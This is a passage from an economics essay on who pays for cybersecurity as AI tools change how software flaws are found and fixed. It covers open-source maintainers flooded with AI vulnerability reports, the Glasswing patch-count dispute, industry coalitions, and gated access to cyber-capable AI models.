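AI may make displacement less important by reducing the labor that attacks require. When attackers depend on human labor, an attack is rival, because an hour spent on one firm can't be spent on another. If AI lets the attacker in the example try both firms, hardening one no longer affects the other. Hardening would then save each firm only 100, so neither would have reason to pay 120 for it. Contagion doesn't depend on a shortage of attackers, so as attacks take less labor, underspending on hardening becomes a greater worry relative to overspending.

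### Why people disagree about the label

Writers who disagree about whether cybersecurity is a public good are often talking about different things. Benjamin Powell, in a 2005 article on the financial services industry, stressed that companies have strong private reasons to protect themselves. Kobayashi separated physical protection, such as locks, from information about security. On the other side, Deirdre Mulligan and Fred Schneider argue for treating cybersecurity as a public good on the model of public health, and Mariarosaria Taddeo (2019) also favors managing it as a public good.

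Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, make the public-health argument in the most detail. They define a good as non-excludable when one party's use doesn't prevent another's, but that is the definition of non-rivalry. The distinction matters because a supplier can charge for a non-rival good if it can keep non-payers out, as with the members-only alert feed.

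Their examples also mix several kinds of good. When researchers publish a flaw or companies share intelligence about attackers, they produce information, which is non-rival. When a bank hardens its systems and forces attackers to develop new methods, any benefit to other firms is a side effect. Other firms may not benefit at all, since attackers can use the better methods they learned on the bank against a hospital. The bank's own protection is private whether or not other firms benefit.

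Email authentication better supports the view that hardening can be a public good. A firm that adopts it publishes information that lets any recipient check whether a message in the firm's name is genuine. Everyone can use that information and nobody uses it up, so this kind of hardening includes a small public good. The firm still has a private reason to supply it, because forgers can cheat its customers and damage its reputation.

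Vaccination, the main comparison in the public-health argument, is similarly mixed. A dose is a private good that protects the person who receives it, while the lower risk to everyone else is an externality. But the incentives may differ from those in computer security. Kunreuther and Heal observe that a person has little reason to get vaccinated when everyone else has been. In their model of connected networks, a firm has the most reason to harden when everyone else has done so. Persuading people to get vaccinated therefore becomes harder as coverage rises, whereas persuading firms in such a network to harden could become easier as more of them do.

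The claims about private incentives are therefore mostly right about hardening itself, while the public-good claims are mostly about its side effects or about information. An externality can justify a security standard, liability for harm to others or a subsidy, even when the good being bought is private. Dykstra and Yurcik propose a national system with common definitions, incident reporting, research and coordinated response. Much of what it would produce is knowledge that any defender could use. The public-good argument supports that part of the plan well, but it gives much less support to having the state patch a bank's servers.

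### Firms without money, staff or urgency

Organizations can lack protection without any free riding, as the earlier water utility example showed. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication and 19 percent had trained any staff in security in the past year.

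Some of this neglect may have been reasonable. Suppose a breach would cost a small clinic $2 million but has only a 1 percent chance of happening each year, because attackers are unlikely to bother with the clinic. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, and the Gordon-Loeb ceiling is about $7,400, far too little to hire anyone. If cheaper attacks raise the chance to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to $400,000 and the ceiling to about $147,000. The clinic then has a strong private reason to harden its network, but it may not have the money.

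Even organizations with money may not find security specialists to hire. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to look for security staff at the same time if attacks increase sharply. A specialist's hours are rival, so when one firm outbids another for them, total protection may hardly change until more people have trained. Firms also tend to raise security spending only after an attack, and rebuilding old systems can then take years.

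A grant would not have fixed the problems that led to Equifax's 2017 breach. The company had money, a security executive and a staffed IT department. It had also paid for an audit, years earlier, that found eight major weaknesses in how it managed patches, and it ignored the advice. When a serious flaw appeared in open-source web software in March 2017, the government warned Equifax, and staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers entered through it in May, and the company took 76 days to notice them.

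The remedy should therefore depend on the obstacle. Grants such as those described earlier can help a clinic that can't pay. For a firm like Equifax, Murphy and Stone recommend giving one senior person authority over security and measuring how long patches take to reach every machine. They also want the law to set minimum standards and let people sue when a careless company loses their data. They warn that the threat of lawsuits may have little effect on small organizations, and propose free or subsidized security audits for them. They describe these audits as public goods, but an audit of one company's network is a private good. The better argument for the subsidy is that the company may be too poor to buy an audit that would also protect other people.

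### What AI tools change for lagging firms

AI can do some of the work these organizations don't have the staff to do. It can review code, monitor network traffic for signs of an intruder and keep a list of every machine and program a company runs. Murphy and Stone think such a list would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. AI can also check whether a newly announced flaw affects a particular system, so a small team doesn't waste time on flaws in features it never uses.

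Attackers gain from AI too, which makes slow patching more dangerous. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. One of the two authors used a 2024 AI model to break into test systems through several serious flaws within hours, working only from a public description of each flaw and the project's record of code changes. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. A company that still takes two months to patch now gives attackers far more time than they need.

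Lagging firms usually delayed because somebody had to approve the update, test it against old programs and accept the risk of an interruption, and seldom because the fix took long to write. Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025 that AI struggled more with reworking old code than with writing new code. That limitation has probably eased as coding systems have improved. But even with a better model, a hospital still has to decide who may shut down its booking system on a weekday to install an update.

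Using AI for ordinary business can also increase how much hardening a firm needs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that gives more capable AI systems wider access to its data before it has learned to limit that access. An intruder who takes over such a system can do more damage. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

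In Choi's model, θ is the AI's capability and λ is the severity of a breach. The firm gains θ per unit of AI it deploys, apart from other benefits and costs that don't depend on capability. If the firm sets its security budget optimally, its security cost (the budget plus the remaining expected loss) is 2√(λθ) − 1 per unit when λθ is at least 1. When λ is 4, doubling θ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the gain but about 1.7 to the security cost, so the firm deploys less AI even though the AI is better. If the firm limits each system to the data it needs, greater capability need not bring greater damage. Organizations with weak controls may therefore gain least from better AI, although the model doesn't estimate how many such organizations there are.

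The most practical change for a small organization may be to do less of the hardening itself. If it moves its records to a hosted service, the provider can patch the software once for all its customers, and AI can help the provider monitor many networks without adding staff. This replaces many separate private goods with something closer to a club good, which the provider can fund from fees. Each customer must still manage its own accounts and devices.

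Relying on a few providers also creates a new shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model financial institutions whose AI agents share the same underlying model. A single fault can affect all of them at once, and adding more institutions doesn't dilute the risk. Institutions that can spread damage to one another also spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage each could spread. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show whether a small bank would be safer on its own. A bank that can't patch its own servers probably gains from moving to a shared service, but it has little reason to consider how its move adds to the damage if that service fails.

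## Who pays for fixes to shared open-source code?

A published fix to shared open-source code is close to a pure public good, because everyone who runs the code can use it, including people who paid nothing. Hardening a network, by contrast, mainly protects the firm that pays for it.

Installing the fix is a private act. Suppose each of the 1,000 companies in the earlier example of a $500,000 fix spends $300 in staff time to install it. The total is $300,000, but each company gains $2,000 from its own $300, so it has no reason to wait for the others. Free riding is a problem for the $500,000 that somebody has to spend before anyone can install the fix.

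### What the code cost and what it is worth

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) that rewriting all widely used open-source code once would cost about $4.15 billion in programmers' wages. They put the cost at about $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much, if every firm that uses the code had to write its own replacement. The gap is so large because the code is non-rival, meaning one copy can serve every firm.

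The larger figure probably overstates what firms would lose, because without open source, software companies would write many of these programs once and sell copies. The paper also estimates that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. Zorz (2026) reports this estimate in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* and notes that most users never pay for open-source software.

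The value of one more fix depends on how many people run the flawed code and what an attacker could do to them, and none of these figures measures it. But the estimates do show that the whole supply of open-source code depends on few people, with about 5 percent of the developers creating 96 percent of the $8.8 trillion in value.

### From discovery to installation

AI has made software flaws easier to find. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models.

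Someone then has to decide whether the report is right, and whether the fault is a security flaw or an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program and library with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says this work takes hours to days per report, and longer for better reports. That is probably because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. Once maintainers confirm a flaw, the fix is usually quick, and AI can help write it. Zorz says that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

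The fix still has to reach a release. In October 2026 the curl project published 24 vulnerabilities along with one new version. Stenberg then updated three older versions, which took 55 patches, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Some projects miss this step. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviews a researcher who looks for fixes that are in a project's main code but not in a released version. These unreleased fixes used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find, presumably for attackers too.

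After the release, other products may have to incorporate the fix. An application can contain many open-source components, and Zorz points out that each one needs its own patch and new release, in sequence. An administrator can install the repaired application only after those steps are finished.

The slowest of these steps limits how many flaws get fixed, much as the weakest link limits a joint defense. If AI finds 100 real flaws a week in a library and its maintainers can handle only ten, finding 200 would not increase the number of fixes. The extra findings may still help if the maintainers can tell which ten flaws are the most dangerous.

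### Anthropic's 629 fixes and VulnCheck's 217

Anthropic uses Claude models to search open-source projects for flaws, and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) is one detailed record of this queue. On November 2, 2026, the dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

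The six outside firms that Anthropic hired to review findings had checked only 1,862 of those reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings that nobody had yet reported, although some of these duplicate known flaws. Even with their help, Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step."

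The dashboard's figures had grown a great deal since May 22, when Anthropic first published its ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities, has followed the ledger since then.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched flaws | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
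| Reports without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reports without a patch tripled, because more than six new reports arrived for every new patch. Some of the reports without a patch will never lead to one, since maintainers may judge the flaw harmless or the report wrong. The counts from different dates are also not perfectly comparable, because by November Anthropic had stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

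VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count. (Project Glasswing is the program through which Anthropic gives selected organizations a strong model for finding flaws.) Of the 7,349 public entries in the ledger on November 2, 217 had the status "fixed", 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, stresses that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since early September but only 15 fixed entries.

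*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two records and found that the individual numbers are correct. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, and the 217 are those that the ledger also marks as fixed. Anthropic's policy includes a 45-day wait after a patch before it publishes the details, which may explain part of the difference but can't easily explain all of it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in early September that the dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws, yet eight weeks later the ledger still marked only 217 as fixed. Exceptions to the policy may account for the rest, or Anthropic may be slow to update the ledger.

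The patch rate depends more on the denominator than on whether the count of fixes is 629 or 217. Garrity divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6 percent. But maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, they had patched 629 (12 percent) by the dashboard's count and 217 (4 percent) by the ledger's.

Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were unimportant, because the program exists to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. The criticism of Anthropic's severity ratings is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Inflated ratings make it harder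 for maintainers to decide what to read first.

Garrity is also skeptical of Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real. By Anthropic's own definition, that share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, but a lagging one because patches take a long time. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault (2026) covered the dispute in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In Anthropic's defense, Cornelißen adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may have used Glasswing to fix their own software without appearing in either count, and that VulnCheck has a product of its own to sell.

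Even 629 may overstate how many patches protect users. The dashboard describes these patches as released, but its glossary defines them only as having "landed", which could include fixes still waiting for a release. Neither definition requires anyone to have installed them.

### Maintainers' attention as a commons

A project that accepts reports from anyone can be overused, like a fishing ground with no limit on boats. Whoever finds a flaw gets the credit, but checking the report takes up the maintainers' limited time, which everyone who reports flaws relies on.

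Suppose a confirmed flaw brings its finder $200 worth of reputation and is worth $4,000 to users, and checking a report takes $400 worth of maintainers' time. If AI makes a report cost only $10 to produce, the finder gains by sending any report with more than a 5 percent chance of being right. Counting the value to users and the maintainers' time, a report is worth sending only if that chance is above about 10 percent. Reports with a chance between 5 and 10 percent therefore overuse the maintainers' time. If the project also pays a $1,000 bounty for each confirmed flaw, the finder's threshold falls below 1 percent. Bounties made more sense when finding a flaw took an expert weeks, because that effort discouraged weak reports.

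In September 2025, the curl project received three or four security reports a week, and its security team of seven usually responded within an hour, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg closed the project's bounty program in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. The problem then changed from bad reports to too many good ones, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). For a time in October 2026, curl was getting about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is about 20 times the September 2025 rate.

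Other large projects have the same trouble. The team behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault in August that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to about 70. In May Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. These duplicates take up maintainers' time and usually add nothing, and secrecy makes the problem worse because people who can't see the list don't know what others have already sent.

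Maintainers can't solve the problem by ignoring minor reports. In the CVE program, which gives publicly known flaws an identifier, someone who finds a real vulnerability can appeal if the project refuses to recognize it. Stenberg expects that someone else would assign the identifier and curl would have to deal with the flaw anyway.

Elinor Ostrom found in studies of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that users can often protect a commons by setting rules for its use. The curl project, for example, now pays no bounties, asks people to explain a flaw briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text, and limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time.

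Stenberg (2026) explains the curl project's largest change, which took effect on October 26, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. People must now report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only more serious ones stay private. Over 90 percent of reports in recent years fell below the new threshold for private handling. Each report still takes as much work, but outsiders can share it. Public handling also gives attackers a little longer to use minor flaws before a release fixes them, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

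The early signs are good. In the week before November 21, curl received only eight reports, and none was a vulnerability. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* also reports that the project had merged code from a record number of people that year, more than 200, and that newcomers were finding work among the public reports. One quiet week is weak evidence, and reviewing newcomers' code also takes Stenberg's time. But unlike a fishing ground, a project can add to its supply of attention, because some of the people who use that attention can learn to provide it.

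Meanwhile, the curl project signed up in late October for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the project received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. In its analysis, Anthropic rated one as medium severity and the rest as low, and it suggested patches for many of them. By November 14 the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

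VulnCheck objects that the scanner shifts the work of checking to maintainers. curl's maintainers had to assess 45 reports to confirm five vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks other people with AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. An opt-in scan at least lets maintainers choose when the reports start. It is better suited to a project like curl, which can import and sort 45 reports partly by script, than to one with a single volunteer.

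### Checking reports before they reach maintainers

Companies can also do the checking themselves. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its owner, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

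*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes how Microsoft and GitHub found flaws in open-source projects and suggested fixes. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out how to fix them. This averaged about two days per project. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

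A maintainer of one of the six, the image-processing program ImageMagick, said that reading and understanding a report used to take half an hour to an hour. At half an hour each, the 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 hours to read, while the 99 reports would take about 50. Microsoft and GitHub still had to pay for sorting through the findings, but they used their own staff's time instead of the shared pool of maintainers' time.

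The maintainers fixed 56 percent of the flaws in the pilot, compared with 12 percent of those on Anthropic's dashboard. But the pilot had an advantage, because its six projects had already received support from a GitHub security fund and got an average of only 17 reports each. In a larger effort, the security company Trail of Bits had counted 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases by about August, and maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23 percent.

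Microsoft could afford to expand its pilot. Covering the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard would take about six person-years if two days per project means two days of one researcher's time, or about 40 if it means two days for all seven researchers. Getting the flaws fixed would be harder. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

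### Do the largest users pay?

The theory of large beneficiaries predicts that companies with enough at stake will pay for fixes that everyone can use. Akrites, a coalition the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, looks like an example. Its more than 20 founding members include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, JPMorganChase, Citi, Ericsson and Vodafone. According to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026), each founding member must provide one to ten engineers and pay a membership fee.

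Akrites' members set out their aims in an open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. A shared security team is to collect reports in confidence, work with maintainers on fixes and return those fixes to the original projects, where anyone can use them. Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no maintainer. It says it will judge its success by how widely users install the patches, a more demanding standard than the number of patches published.

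Akrites therefore combines a club with a public good. Members get benefits that depend on their fee, but non-members get the finished fixes free. The one-engineer minimum also helps when two cloud companies would each wait for the other to pay, because each member can see that the others have committed something.

The coalition is still small. With 20 members, it would have between 20 and 200 engineers. The 4,458 reports from Anthropic that have no patch would take 20 engineers about a year, or 200 engineers about a month, if each report needed one day of an engineer's time. That is within Stenberg's range of hours to days. At $1,000 a day per engineer, the work would cost about $4.5 million, which any of the largest members could pay alone.

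Nobody has simply paid it, which suggests that money isn't the only obstacle. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, argues in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that grants alone won't relieve the security teams. An outside engineer has to learn the project first, and its maintainers still have to review the work. Maintainers also have good reason to be careful about whom they let in. In 2024, a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool, was found to have planted a backdoor in it after spending about two years earning its maintainer's trust.

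Akrites' results so far are hard to judge because what seem to be the latest figures count incoming reports instead of fixes. In August its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, told Poireault that it had already received thousands of reports, about 30 percent of them duplicates. The platform for handling them was due to go live in September. If the platform removes the duplicates before maintainers see them, it will save maintainers a good deal of attention even if Akrites' engineers never write a patch.

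The US government has a program with a similar purpose. Poireault reports that the White House launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 to create a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are expected to take part. Governments can avoid free riding by taxing everyone who benefits, but the White House said Gold Eagle would use "existing authorities and resources," which sounds more like coordination than new money. The program's effect on open-source code will depend largely on whether the agencies assign people to write and review fixes.

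Having several coordinators could also burden maintainers. Besides the government program, Poireault counts at least five projects that companies and foundations announced within about two months, including Red Hat's Lightwell and Chainguard's Athena. A maintainer who hears from all of them about the same flaw would have the same problem Torvalds had in May. Akrites has promised to align its work with the government's, which would help if the others did so too.

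The record only partly fits the theory. Large users are contributing, and most of what Akrites produces should be free to all. But the AI companies among them also sell the tools that find the flaws, so they may be paying partly to protect their reputation or win customers. We also can't know how much of this work the members would have done separately. The theory also predicts that large payers will choose the fixes that suit them, which is easier to check because the programs state which projects they favor.

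### The projects that sponsors miss

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure and user security, and typically excludes new ones. It is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Microsoft and GitHub's six projects were all well known, and Akrites promises last-resort maintenance only for critical packages. Focusing limited effort on such projects is sensible because a flaw in a popular library endangers more people. But it leaves out projects with a few thousand users and one overworked maintainer, where a sponsor's help would be least likely to replace help from someone else.

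The coalition's promise may soon be tested by Mbed TLS, an encryption library whose maintainers have announced that they will stop working on it from April 2027. Stenberg doubts that a new team will appear in time and may have to drop curl's support for the library. If Akrites considers Mbed TLS critical, its members will have to maintain it for years, a much larger commitment than fixing a list of flaws.

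A large company may also depend on a small project without knowing it. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in an application, and Zorz reports that the vast majority of open-source applications don't come with one, despite US and European mandates. A bank that doesn't know it uses a library has no reason to pay for its upkeep, however much it would lose if the library failed. Better lists could lead some of these companies to pay, but someone would still have to check which components lack a maintainer, because the lists wouldn't show that.

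Even well-known open-source foundations have very different incomes. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million. GitHub is adding $5.5 million in funding and cloud computing credits to its open-source security fund, ITPro reports. Credits can pay for another scan, but a project short of reviewers needs people's time more.

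The problem became visible to the public in October 2026, when a large share of websites went down in the same week. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) connects the outages to PHP, an open-source programming language used by nearly 70 percent of websites. Stenberg mentions that a PHP flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a server became known that week. Quintin, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, says PHP depends on a few volunteers working in their free time, and argues that corporations should contribute both money and people.

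The economics supports much of this argument. Companies that run websites can free ride on PHP, so they are likely to contribute too little. Quintin is also right to ask for people as well as money, because much of the work takes experienced reviewers' time. But Automattic, JetBrains and other companies that depend on PHP did set up the PHP Foundation in 2021 to pay some of its developers. Large beneficiaries therefore pay something here too, though the outages suggest that it may not be enough.

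More funding might not have prevented the flaw. The curl code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and the project still published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release. Funding PHP's developers also wouldn't get their fixes installed on millions of separate servers. Stenberg upgraded PHP on a personal blog site, and other site owners had to do the same or pay a hosting company to do it.

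## Who gets early access to strong AI models and unreleased fixes?

Some defenders can prepare before a fix is public. They may have an AI model that finds flaws other people can't yet find, or they may belong to the small group that hears about a flaw early. Both advantages are excludable and lose much of their value once everyone else has the same capability or information.

### A club with limited capacity

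The strongest AI models run on servers that their makers control. A customer sends in code and gets back an answer, but never receives the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Every request passes through the maker's system, so the maker can easily exclude users by checking who is asking, refusing certain requests or closing accounts. The maker of an open-weight model permanently gives up this control, because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

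Access to a strong AI model is a club good with a capacity limit, like the swimming pool in Buchanan's theory of clubs. The model's weights are non-rival, since answering one customer leaves them unchanged, but the chips that produce the answer are rival. Suppose a maker has enough chips for 1,000 code scans a day. If 50 members want ten scans each, nobody has to wait. If 120 members want ten each, 200 scans a day don't get done.

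Capacity became a political issue in the spring of 2026, when about 50 organizations had access to Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. The White House opposed adding roughly 70 more, partly because officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint." Outsiders can't check who was right, but the dispute would make no sense if the chips weren't rival.

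Charging for use can ration chips. Anthropic charged members $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, so a scan with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $375. But charging doesn't separate defenders from attackers, and OpenAI warns customers that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to its security program. An extra member of a swimming pool crowds only the other members, whereas an extra user of a model that can break into computers may harm people outside the club. The best membership is therefore smaller than it would be if chips were the only constraint.

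### From chosen partners to application forms

At first, Anthropic itself chose which organizations got early access. *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 267,000 scans at $375 each, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

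In June 2026, Project Glasswing added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. The announcement estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The project's roughly 200 members are at most 0.2 percent of that number.

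OpenAI relied more on rules that anyone could try to meet. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and expanded in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." But OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. By September, its successor program, Daybreak, had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces.

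On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 diverted some high-risk security and biology requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Glasswing's members could upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's filter would also divert some legitimate security work. Outsiders, who previously couldn't use any model of this class, could now use one for ordinary programming, and only some of its uses remained a club good.

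Governments can exclude people too. On June 12 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to both models, even for paying members of the club, and it didn't allow access again until July 1.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate program for security professionals. The company's generally available models still block most security work beyond everyday tasks such as code review, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Both companies now take applications for different levels of access.

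| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws, responding to break-ins | Paid plan and identity check |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized test attacks | 75 users, proof of experience |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 users, review with the US government |
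| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Common defensive work | Fewer refusals only on some older models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Companies and other organizations | More sensitive tests, with specialized models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved individuals use its Mythos models for defensive work. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red, so independent researchers usually get OpenAI's newest models only with the standard safeguards.

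Vetting takes staff time, so it can also get crowded. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is making reviews take longer.

An organization that can't join an early-access program may be able to buy the results from a member. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists security companies and consultancies, such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture, that can use its models to serve customers without giving them access. Anthropic approves similar services, in which the customer gets finished work that the supplier's staff have checked. A town's water utility then needs only a contract with a member, though it has to pay for the member's staff. Donated credits can cover part of the cost. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of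 such credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure.

### The case for favoring defenders

These programs resemble "differential access," a strategy researchers proposed in 2025 for shaping access to a model so that it helps defenders more than attackers. If the model poses little risk, its developer promotes it to everyone. If it poses more, the developer gives stronger abilities only to users it has checked. If it is very dangerous, the developer denies access by default but still admits a few defenders or runs the model on their behalf.

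The main argument for the strategy is that denying everyone access doesn't stop attackers for long. They can use open-weight models that are slightly behind the best ones, steal a strong model or, if they work for a government, build their own. Defenders who respect the restrictions would then face attackers with better tools. Defenders also need time to adapt a new model to their systems, so the proposal is to give major software makers a head start of, for example, 90 days.

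Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, early access mainly gives the club's members extra time to fix flaws, and members that only make long lists of flaws will have wasted much of it. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough, and began sending engineers to work on site with operators of critical infrastructure.

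The proposal ranks defenders by how well they could use a model safely and by how much others depend on them. The second criterion makes economic sense. Suppose a bank and a company that makes control software for water utilities both want the last place. The bank would gain $10 million by scanning its own systems. The software company would gain only $1 million, but its fixes would also save 5,000 utilities $4,000 each, for a total benefit of $21 million. The bank would still win an auction. Choosing members by how many people their work protects can therefore produce more total benefit than selling places to the highest bidder.

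The first criterion is harder to defend on economic grounds, because it favors organizations that are already well protected. Even Anthropic's lowest level requires organizations to have multi-factor authentication, which most businesses in the UK survey mentioned earlier didn't use. The requirement is sensible, since an attacker who stole a clinic's login would get the clinic's access to the model, but it keeps out many of the organizations that most need help. To address this, the proposal recommends reaching weak organizations through their suppliers, as both companies now do.

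The proposal also mentions concerns about competition but leaves them to other research. A security company with early access can offer a service that its rivals can't match, even if its staff are no better. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also sells its own code-scanning product, Claude Security, so some applicants may be its competitors. Early members also keep an advantage. According to *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), Glasswing's existing members moved into the top level automatically, while new applicants must go through a review with the US government.

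The proposal's remedy is for developers to be open about how they choose who gets early access. Published criteria make favoritism easier to spot, and Anthropic's application rules are now quite detailed. But such criteria don't help an applicant who meets all of them and still waits months while a competitor uses the model. A deadline for decisions, or an appeal to someone outside the company, would do more for competition.

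### How many people should know about a flaw?

During an embargo, each extra party told the secret can protect its own systems or customers sooner, but may also leak it, by accident or on purpose. There can therefore be a best number of parties to tell, even though one party's use of the knowledge doesn't leave less for the others.

A simple model shows how the size depends on the risk. Suppose each holder's preparation is worth b, each has an independent chance p of leaking, and a leak costs outsiders H and makes all the preparation worthless. Adding the nth holder brings a benefit of b if the newcomer keeps the secret, and destroys the other holders' preparation and harms outsiders if not. It is worthwhile as long as

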